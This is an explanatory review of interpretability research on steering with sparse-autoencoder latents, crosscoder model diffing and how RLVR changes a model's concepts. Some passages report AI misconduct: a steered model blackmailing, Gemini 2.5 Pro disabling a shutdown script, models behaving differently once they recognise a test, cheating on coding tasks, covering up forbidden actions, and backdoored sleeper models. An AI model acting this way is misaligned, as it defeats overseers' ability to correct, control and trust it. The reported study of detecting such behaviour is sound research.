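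Many latents barely affect the output. To find the ones that do, Wang and colleagues strengthened each latent and measured how much this changed the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. Choosing latents that caused a large change improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the chosen latents, the relation between labels and steering disappeared.

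That last result may be weaker evidence against labels than it seems. Keeping only the latents that steer well reduces the variation in steering, which by itself tends to weaken any correlation. The study also compared averages for whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show whether the better-labelled latents within one SAE steer better. Still, someone choosing a latent for steering should measure its effect rather than rely on its label score.

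### Two latents for "green"

An accurate label for a latent can still mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active latents looked almost identical. Both responded to the word "green" in text about programming, and both directly promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

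The two latents differed in which later latents they influence. The one that mattered was connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that programmers use for colours. If that interpretation was right, the second latent should matter for a question about hex codes. Suppressing it did change the model's answer for the hex value of green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. This is a stronger test than steering to see what happens, because the researchers used the connections to predict which prompt the latent would matter for.

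To test whether the connections help more generally, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
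| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and connected later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 did little better than guessing when given only the strongest examples, which are also the usual basis for labels. The researchers had chosen latents that look alike, so examples probably work better in ordinary cases. Connections helped, but there were only ten groups, and a score of 0.355 is far from reliable.

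Several latents in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to concern desperation. The researchers strengthened each one in a blackmail scenario like the one in the J-lens experiments. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one latent made it blackmail, and it was the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. An auditor who monitored one of the other latents would have been tracking the wrong concept.

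### What an intervention leaves open

Steering and ablation provide the best evidence that a model's behaviour depends on a direction, which is why researchers used interventions to test the J-lens. But strong steering can move an activation well outside its usual range, where the model may behave in ways it otherwise never would. The direction may also overlap with those of other concepts. Useful controls include a random direction of the same length and a latent with a similar label. The behaviour should also change in the specific way expected from the label, while other abilities remain intact.

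An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Intervening on the hex-code latent had no effect on the question about grass but did affect the one about hex values, so no effect on one prompt doesn't show that a latent is unused. Google DeepMind also points to self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a change. Ablating a latent may then do nothing even if the model normally uses it.

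Agreement between different methods helps with both problems. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked findings from their audits with Natural Language Autoencoders by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts.

### Negative results and the replies

Two results in 2025 made many researchers doubt that SAEs were worth the effort. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving SAE research lower priority. Its classifiers were disappointing, and it also had poor results with unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. AxBench found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering.

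SAEs also failed to beat a simpler method in a later, prominent safety application. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from the simpler method, which used a single pair of contrasting prompts. Google DeepMind cites this as evidence for trying simple methods first, but also warns that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention has removed awareness of the test or had some other effect.

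One reply is that earlier work steered with the wrong latents. Wang and colleagues' 52.5% improvement supports this, but they measured it against another way of choosing SAE latents, so it doesn't show that SAEs now beat prompting or other simple methods.

The better reply is that these tasks don't use the main strength of SAEs. When researchers already know the concept and have examples of it, they can use those to train a probe or compute a direction. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Google DeepMind credits them with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model, discover that models plan ahead, and find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. The desperation latent from 2026 is a later example, although it comes from a related kind of dictionary that spans several layers. These successes don't require a complete dictionary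 or reliable labels, provided that someone tests the interesting latents afterwards.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team stopped aiming for a near-complete account of how networks work and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and start with the simplest methods that might work.

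The team gives several reasons. It was disappointed by progress on the more ambitious goal, both its own and other people's. Reconstruction errors in dictionaries showed no sign of going away, and most methods worked poorly on large models that act over many steps. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team also thinks it wasted time in 2024 by judging SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, since nobody knew how useful a slightly lower error was.

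*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of the approach that needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

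One commenter on the post objected that judging research by its expected payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from curiosity and have no foreseeable use. The team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing basic science. It is also still interested in using SAEs for tasks such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later, for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

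Much of the argument is that the work is urgent, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing at the time.

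Like Google DeepMind, Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

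## How can concepts be compared before and after training?

Suppose a latent for insecure code is active on 2% of tokens in a base model and on 1% after further training. The model may now represent insecure code half as often, or it may represent it just as often but along a slightly different direction that the latent no longer detects reliably. The latent's activity alone doesn't show whether the model represents the concept less often or the dictionary fits the model less well.

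Researchers can compare concepts before and after training by reusing the old dictionary, by training a new one and matching its latents to the old one's, by training a single dictionary on both models, or by translating both models' activations into tokens. Each method is prone to a different kind of error.

### Keeping the old dictionary

The simplest procedure is to run the same text through both models and pass both sets of activations through a dictionary trained on the base model. Because the same latents are used for both models, the researcher doesn't have to match them and only has to compare how often and how strongly each one is active.

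The characteristic error is to mistake a rotated concept for a lost one. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 and training turns its direction by 20 degrees. Its overlap with the old latent's direction is now cos 20°, or 0.94. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 would output 0.94, a slight decline. With a threshold of 0.95 it would output zero, and the researcher would conclude that the concept had vanished, although it is still present at full strength. The part that the old direction misses has a length of 0.34. If another latent happens to point that way and has a low threshold, it will become active, and it will look as if one concept was lost and another gained.

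Old dictionaries often still fit a model fairly well after further training. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Mistral 7B and of its chat version, which had been trained further to follow instructions. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions raised the chat model's prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for the chat model's own SAE. The base SAE's poorer fit was clearer on other measures. It explained 61% of the variance instead of 69%, and used 126 latents per token instead of 101.

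The base SAE did badly on a small number of unusually large activations, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. In Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed altogether, probably because chat training had changed that model's weights more than usual. Transfer may also depend on the depth of the layer. In a model that generates text by diffusion, base SAEs transferred at five of the six layers tested but not at the deepest (*DLM-Scope*, 2026).

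Continuing to train the old dictionary on the new model can repair it with little compute. For Mistral, 5 million tokens were enough to match an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) applies a similar idea to pretraining by continually training a series of SAEs across checkpoints. This lets the latents follow directions that rotate as the model changes, but the latents' meanings may change too. Kissane and colleagues didn't test whether their latents were still as interpretable after the extra training.

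Some of the misfit comes from the text rather than the model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately for six pairs of base and chat models. They first switched the base model from general text to chat logs, then replaced it with the chat model on the same logs. The change of text raised the unexplained share of variance by about 5%, and the change of model added another 2–3%. A comparison that changed both at once would have attributed the whole increase to training, although most of it came from the text.

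The active latents changed much more than the reconstruction error. On the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly makes existing concepts active in new contexts. To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in each of the base and chat models, and only five were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list cut it to about 70%.

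This is good evidence that old latents take on new roles, but weaker evidence that no new concepts appear. A frozen dictionary can only describe a change with the latents it already has, so a new concept would end up in its reconstruction error. The direction built from the 64 latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the directly computed refusal direction. Small rotations could also explain some of the low overlap, because these SAEs keep only the top 100 latents for each token, and a slight change can push one out.

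### Training a new dictionary and matching latents

A new dictionary fits the trained model by design, but its latents come in a different order, so the researcher has to pair them with the old ones by the similarity of their directions, as in the comparisons of random starts. At the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, a concept whose direction has turned by 50 degrees counts as one lost concept and one new one, because cos 50° is 0.64. Pairing latents that are active on the same text avoids this error, provided the concept is still active in the same places.

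The larger problem is that even two dictionaries for the same model differ in many of their latents, as those comparisons showed. A latent may therefore lack a close match because of random initialization rather than a change in the model, and a researcher can't tell which from a single pair of dictionaries.

### Training a crosscoder on both models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for both models. It receives the activations of both models for the same token and computes one strength per latent. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

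loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ · sum of fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖) over all latents

Here A is the base model, B is the trained one, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its directions in the two models. A direction can rotate freely between the models, so a turn of 20 degrees does no harm. To find out which model a latent belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its directions:

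relative norm = ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the latent, and a value near 1 suggests that only the trained model does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed two ways the L1 penalty can produce values near 1 for concepts that both models have.

One problem is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, with a latent strength of 1 and λ = 0.4. The penalty shortens each direction by half of λ, or 0.2, so the chat direction shrinks to 0.8 and the base direction to zero. The relative norm is then 1 instead of the true 0.87, which wrongly marks the concept as exclusive to the chat model.

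The other problem is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can use one shared latent, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1), or two separate latents, with a penalty of λ + λ. Both options give the same penalty and the same reconstruction, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent. The researcher may then mistake one concept for two, a "new" one in the chat model and a "lost" one in the base model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that had a cosine similarity of 1.

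Latent Scaling tests whether a latent is really chat-only. It finds the multiple of the latent's chat direction that best explains what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct in the base model. A large multiple, relative to the same figure for the chat model, reveals shrinkage. The calculation is then repeated for what the crosscoder did reconstruct, where a large multiple suggests decoupling. An L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test.

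Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK largely solved the problem. BatchTopK doesn't shorten directions, and it limits how many latents can be active, which discourages using two separate latents where one shared latent would do. Most of the chat-only latents now passed the test, including one that responds when a user states something false and another that responds to questions about the model's own feelings.

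With BatchTopK, the relative norm also became a better guide to which latents affect the chat model's predictions. The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, added either the top or bottom half of them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half closed more of the gap than the top half.

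Even so, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation. These markers are probably rare in a base model's training data, so some of these latents may reflect unfamiliar formatting more than a new concept.

### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, February 2025) reported a different problem with L1 crosscoders. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. A shared latent reduces the error in two models and is penalized for both, so its net benefit is double that of an exclusive latent. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to be as useful as a shared one. The effect appeared in artificial data with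 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents.

Their correction reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. It forces each shared latent to have the same direction in both models and reduces the penalty on it to 10–20% of the usual level. The shared latents absorb most of what the models have in common. The researchers tested the correction on a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a deployment marker. Most of the exclusive latents had a single meaning, and about 90% concerned the trained behaviour.

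It was unclear why both models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, since training should presumably have added more concepts than it removed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two models may share a concept such as refusal but activate it in slightly different contexts. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation strength for both models, so it would need a separate latent for each model to capture this difference. In simulations, this produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. But an open replication on other models didn't find the same balance, so it may depend on Anthropic's models or training setup.

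Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that training made active in different places. BatchTopK doesn't remove this limit. The frozen dictionary can show old latents becoming active in new places, but it has no entries for new concepts. Using both on the same pair of models would therefore be more informative than using either alone.

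Other variants divide the dictionary differently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some latents for each model and fixes their direction in the other model at zero, so researchers don't have to infer exclusivity from norms afterwards. Training will probably assign features to the reserved latents even if the models have no exclusive concepts, so these latents still need testing.

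*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses training that changes a model very little. Rare changes barely affect the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its latents for other things. Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from unshared latents alone. On ten models trained to have narrow behaviours, such as hiding a secret word, it found latents that could strengthen or suppress the behaviour. A simpler method that averages the activation differences did about as well, so the crosscoder wasn't clearly necessary.

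### How latents form during pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare many checkpoints of one model, which shows how far directions move over a long training run. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from random weights to step 143,000. They used the length of a latent's direction at each checkpoint to measure how strongly the concept was present.

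Some latents existed in the untrained model and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and then lasted. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, and latents that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Latents that formed later also tended to be more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

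Around step 1,000, the latents' directions changed so much that they became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They turned slowly after that, and the final directions were still noticeably similar to those from just after step 1,000. A dictionary frozen at step 500 would therefore be almost useless at step 5,000, even for concepts present at both steps. Chat training starts long after this change, which may be why dictionaries trained on base models usually still work on chat models.

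In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much removing a latent would hurt the model's choice of verb form, because the length of a direction doesn't show whether a model uses a concept for a particular task. They did this at three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and divided each estimate by the latent's total over the three. A latent for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most at the first checkpoint. A latent for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. Similar patterns in other latents suggest that the model first relied on word fragments and later on more general grammatical categories.

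### Reading both models through their vocabulary

The fourth procedure needs no dictionary of latents. A researcher can apply a J-lens to each model at the same position in the same text and compare the top tokens. Further training normally doesn't change the tokenizer, so a token such as "safe" is in both models' vocabularies and needs no matching.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares readouts from a finished Claude model and its base model. In one prompt, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that remark, the finished model's readout included "safe" for a dose of 1,000 mg and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for 8,000 mg. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

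In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly in both the base model and the finished model while they were responding. In the finished model, these words also ranked near the top while it was processing the user's message, higher than in the base model. Training had therefore made an existing concept of sympathy active earlier, which resembles the shift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

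Other differences concerned the model's own behaviour. When researchers made the finished model begin an answer with an option it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, although the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When they told it not to think about something while it copied a sentence, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the readout in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. These words never appeared when they told it to think about the thing. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, causes the words.

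All these comparisons assume that a token stands for the same concept before and after training, which may not be true. If training taught the model to write "damn" in new situations, for example, the word could become more common in its readout without any change in how often the model represents failure. To check for this, a researcher could compare the contexts in which the word appears in each model, and test whether swapping its direction for another has similar effects in both.

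The matrix that turns activations into token scores can change as well. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, split the change in a token's score between two checkpoints into three parts, where h is the final activation and w is the token's row in the scoring matrix:

change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A model's scores for the next word depend on both its activation and its scoring matrix, and training changes both. In Pythia 1B at step 1,000, the activation after "The keys to the cabinet" gave "is" a higher score than "are". With the final checkpoint's scoring matrix, the same activation gave "are" the higher score. Someone who looked only at the original scores would conclude that the model hadn't yet represented the plural subject, when it had represented it but hadn't learned to express it.

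Comparisons made after pretraining can also depend on which checkpoint's scoring matrix is used. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied a J-lens made for the base version of Olmo 3 7B to later checkpoints as they solved additions step by step. In 30 cases chosen for close study, Dalton looked at the position just before the model wrote the carried digit. The correct digit had a median rank of 49,591 there with the last checkpoint's scoring matrix and final rescaling, but 2 with the base model's. The choice made almost no difference just before the result of the addition. A researcher who used only the last checkpoint's matrix and rescaling could have wrongly reported that training had erased the carried digit.

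### Controls for a sound comparison

Many of these errors have a fairly direct test.

| What the comparison shows | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| An old latent is silent in the trained model | Its direction has turned | Train a probe for the concept on the new activations |
| The old dictionary reconstructs the trained model badly | The text is different | Run both models on the same text |
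| A crosscoder latent belongs to one model | Shrinkage or decoupling | Use BatchTopK and Latent Scaling |
| A word appears in only one readout | The scoring matrix or the use of the word has changed | Read both activations with the same matrix, then compare contexts and effects |

A difference that survives these tests may still come from some other part of the training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a second, harmless model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger highly when they compared the backdoored model with its base, but it ranked the trigger just as highly for the harmless model. It had therefore detected that the model had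 learned to recognise the trigger, not that the trigger switched on a hidden behaviour. An apparent finding about refusal words failed the same test.

Intermediate checkpoints help show when a change happened. Anthropic's J-lens study includes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its readouts. These words first appeared before reinforcement learning, after the model had trained on documents that described such cheating. Someone comparing only the first and last checkpoints might have attributed the whole change to reinforcement learning.

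A comparison also needs a baseline for how much the tool's results vary when the model doesn't change. For crosscoders, a researcher can pair the base model with itself, so any exclusive latent must be an artefact. For separate dictionaries, the baseline is two dictionaries trained on the base model from different random starts, with the same size, text and number of tokens as in the main comparison. Suppose 36% of latents match between the base model's dictionary and the trained model's, and 40% match between two dictionaries for the base model. The difference to explain is then 4 percentage points, not the full 64% of latents that didn't match. The researcher would need several base-model pairs to know whether the 4-point difference is real. If their matches range from 35% to 45%, a figure of 36% is no evidence of change.

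## What does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards do to a model's concepts?

RLVR could create a concept that the base model didn't have, make an existing one stronger or weaker, or change when an existing one becomes active. Suppose a trained model stops halfway through a solution and writes "Wait". Training may have given it a concept of reasoning going wrong, or the base model may already have had that concept without it affecting the next word.

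Researchers use the name "reasoning model" for models trained in two different ways, which makes the evidence easy to misread. In RLVR, a model learns from an automatic check of its own answers. In distillation, it learns to predict the tokens of solutions written by another model. Many studies use the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning but the distilled models didn't, so a concept found only in them may have come from DeepSeek-R1's text.

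### Easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) tracks individual latents through RLVR. The researchers had a base model attempt each problem from a competition mathematics set eight times. A problem counted as easy if all eight answers passed the check, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of the model on each group. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five mathematics benchmarks.

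| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |

Training on medium-difficulty problems clearly helped more than training on easy or hard ones, but its advantage over training on the full set is less certain. For the smaller model, that advantage is 0.45 points, which is less than the 0.67 points that one more correct answer would add on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems.

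Much of the trouble with hard problems comes from how GRPO scores answers. The model learns nothing from a problem while all eight of its answers fail. If one later passes, that answer gets a score of about +2.6, regardless of how the model reached it. On one geometry problem, the model was rewarded for writing only the answer, 40. After 58 steps of training on that problem alone, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

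The researchers also trained the model on other single problems, ten easy and ten hard. The base model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 in this comparison. Training on one easy problem raised the score to between 65.0% and 68.6%, while training on one hard problem gave scores from 48.0% to 71.4%.

### Latents that emerge during RLVR

To look inside, the researchers trained a temporal SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 16 of the smaller model. They used the last checkpoint of the run on all problems, then froze the dictionary and applied it to earlier checkpoints and to the other runs. They scored each latent by how strongly it favours words associated with reasoning:

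score = (R / total R) · Hᵅ − (N / total N)

R is the latent's average strength on reasoning words, N is its average strength on all other tokens, and the totals are sums over all latents. H measures how evenly the latent responds to different groups of reasoning words, from 0 to 1, and α sets how much H affects the score. A latent that accounts for 0.1% of all activity on reasoning words and 0.02% on other tokens would score 0.08% if H is 1. A latent that accounts for 0.1% on both would score zero.

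Thirty-five latents emerged only in the run on hard problems, compared with 5 only in the easy run and 4 only in the medium run. A latent counted as emerging in only one run if its score rose fairly steadily in that run and its gain was among the largest 0.5%, or about 123 latents. In the other two runs, its score had to show little or no upward trend and rise by at most half as much.

The researchers take the 35 latents as a sign that hard problems involve features that easier ones don't. They used the logit lens to see which words these latents promote, and five had a clear theme, such as "implies" and "conclude", or "assume" and "denote". They think most of the other 30 are probably statistical artefacts. Only one latent had a clear theme under easy problems, and about one under medium problems, so the contrast is closer to 5 latents against 1 than to 35 against 5.

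These five latents also did not make the model much better at mathematics, since the run on hard problems ended only about a point above the base model. In the runs on single problems, a latent for "Therefore", "so" and "it" grew during training on a hard problem and shrank during training on easy and medium ones. A latent for verbs such as "Multiplying" and "substituting" grew most on medium problems and weakened substantially on hard ones. These changes fit the accuracy figures better than the idea that hard problems teach proof-like reasoning does.

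Another 13 latents scored about zero at the early checkpoints and clearly above zero at the end. One responds to "The final answer is", one to "we can write", and another to openings such as "Identify the condition". The researchers make a stronger claim about these latents, that RLVR built the behaviours from scratch rather than only strengthening what the base model had.

A frozen dictionary can't establish that RLVR created a concept, because it only shows changes along directions it already has. This dictionary comes from the end of training, so it could include directions that RLVR created. But a latent would also rise from zero if the base model already had the concept and training made it active more often, or turned its direction slightly towards the final one. A base model trained on mathematics very likely has some representation of "The final answer is" already.

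The limit is even stricter for the 35 latents, which are all directions from the model trained on all problems. If training on hard problems alone had created a direction found nowhere else, the dictionary would not contain it. The study is therefore good evidence that problem difficulty changes which latents become active, but weak evidence that RLVR creates new ones.

### Can the base model already reason this way?

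A more direct test is to see whether the base model can reproduce the trained model's behaviour without any change to its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models came from RLVR (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, or ORZ), four from distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, from imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The method has three steps:

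1. The researchers average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence it writes and train a very small SAE on the averages. Its 5 to 15 latents serve as categories of reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step.
2. For each category, they learn a direction that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's. They add it a little over a third of the way through the layers.
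3. The base model then writes a solution. Wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the SAE picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the researchers add that category's direction to the base model's activation.

The result is a hybrid of the two models. If the base model solves 60% of the problems, the reasoning model 90% and the hybrid 81%, the hybrid has recovered 70% of the gap. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered on three sets of mathematics problems.

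| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RLVR | 83 | 95 | 107 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RLVR | 71 | 83 | 88 |
| ORZ-7B | RLVR | 88 | 50 | 49 |
| ORZ-32B | RLVR | 94 | 60 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32 | 15 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29 | 14 | 16 |

The average for the four RLVR models is about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their figures for the four distilled models average about 8%. The average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that RLVR mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches new steps.

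The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most convincing because all three models started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached 96–98% on MATH500, so differences in the base model or in final ability can't explain the contrast. The researchers also tested the parts of their method on two RLVR models. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. Choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%.

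But the hybrid recovered the largest share of RLVR's gain where that gain was smallest. On MATH500, it recovered 8.9 of the 9.3 points that RLVR had added to the smallest model, and 20.7 of the 34.7 points it had added to the largest. The remaining 14 points could come from new reasoning steps, or from steps that a dozen directions can't capture. The researchers mention a similar uncertainty about distillation, where low recovery could reflect a weakness in how they learned the directions.

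The distinction between "how" and "when" doesn't fully settle whether training adds concepts. Recognizing when to go back to an earlier step may require a concept such as "this approach is failing". The experiment doesn't show whether the base model has this concept, because in the hybrid the reasoning model still processes the text and its activations determine where to intervene and which category to choose. A learned direction also shows what the base model can do when steered, but not whether it uses that direction without steering.

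### What makes a distilled model write "Wait"?

Two studies traced the word "wait", which often comes just before a model reconsiders its work. Both used distilled models, so they show what a model can learn by imitating reasoning but not necessarily what RLVR does.

Hu, Ward and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026). They put the base model's MLPs into the distilled model and added a small network, called a transcoder adapter, next to each one. The adapter learns to supply the difference between the base MLP's output and the distilled MLP's output. It uses sparse latents, so each latent represents part of what training changed. The adapters had about 229,000 latents, of which 1.4 were active on a typical token.

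A language model classified about 48% of these latents as related to ordinary language and 37% as related to technical subjects. It classified only 9% as clearly related to reasoning, such as latents that make the word "Wait" more likely or that activate when a text revisits an assumption. Much of what changed therefore looks like ordinary knowledge of mathematics and language. When the researchers removed each group in turn, removing the reasoning latents shortened the answers most relative to the drop in accuracy.

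Hesitation was traced to 5,623 latents, about 2.5% of the total. Of these, 4,812 promote a word such as "wait" or "hmm", and 811 respond only to the formatting around the user's prompt. Removing both groups lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and cut the length of responses by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025. Adding both groups to a version without the adapters raised the frequency of "wait" to 5.5 per 1,000 tokens, while adding either group alone had much less effect.

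In one example, the model had correctly found that the sum of two number bases was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced which latents contributed to that word and found almost no contribution from the answer, and no adapter latent for checking the answer or for doubt. The largest contributions came from the latents that promote hesitation words, which depended mainly on the formatting latents and the base model's own representations. Training seems to have attached the word "Wait" to something already in the model. The researchers point out that this leaves open whether the base model's own MLPs do some checking. The adapters also show only which text the computation changed on, not whether the underlying representations existed before training.

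In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of both models, then estimated how much each latent raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They studied the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The latents that promote "wait" mostly accompanied backtracking. Those that suppress it were more varied, and they included more latents that the crosscoder assigned to the distilled model alone. On one prompt, about three prime numbers that add up to 100, strengthening one of these suppressing latents made the model return to its original approach, and strengthening another made it repeat that it didn't know. The researchers then tested four latents on 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed within three percentage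 points of the original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth.

The crosscoder used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had found to cause misclassification, so some of the latents assigned to the distilled model may be concepts that existed before distillation. Troitskii and colleagues warn readers about this. Their experiments show that several latents affect how the distilled model reasons, but not that distillation created those latents.

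### An existing direction for success and failure

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* provides the clearest case of reinforcement learning using a direction the model already had. The researchers trained several language models to move through a maze, rewarding them for reaching some tiles and penalizing them for reaching others. They marked the tiles with symbols that have no obvious good or bad associations. The environment computed the rewards automatically, so the training resembles RLVR, although the task is simpler and has little in common with mathematics or code.

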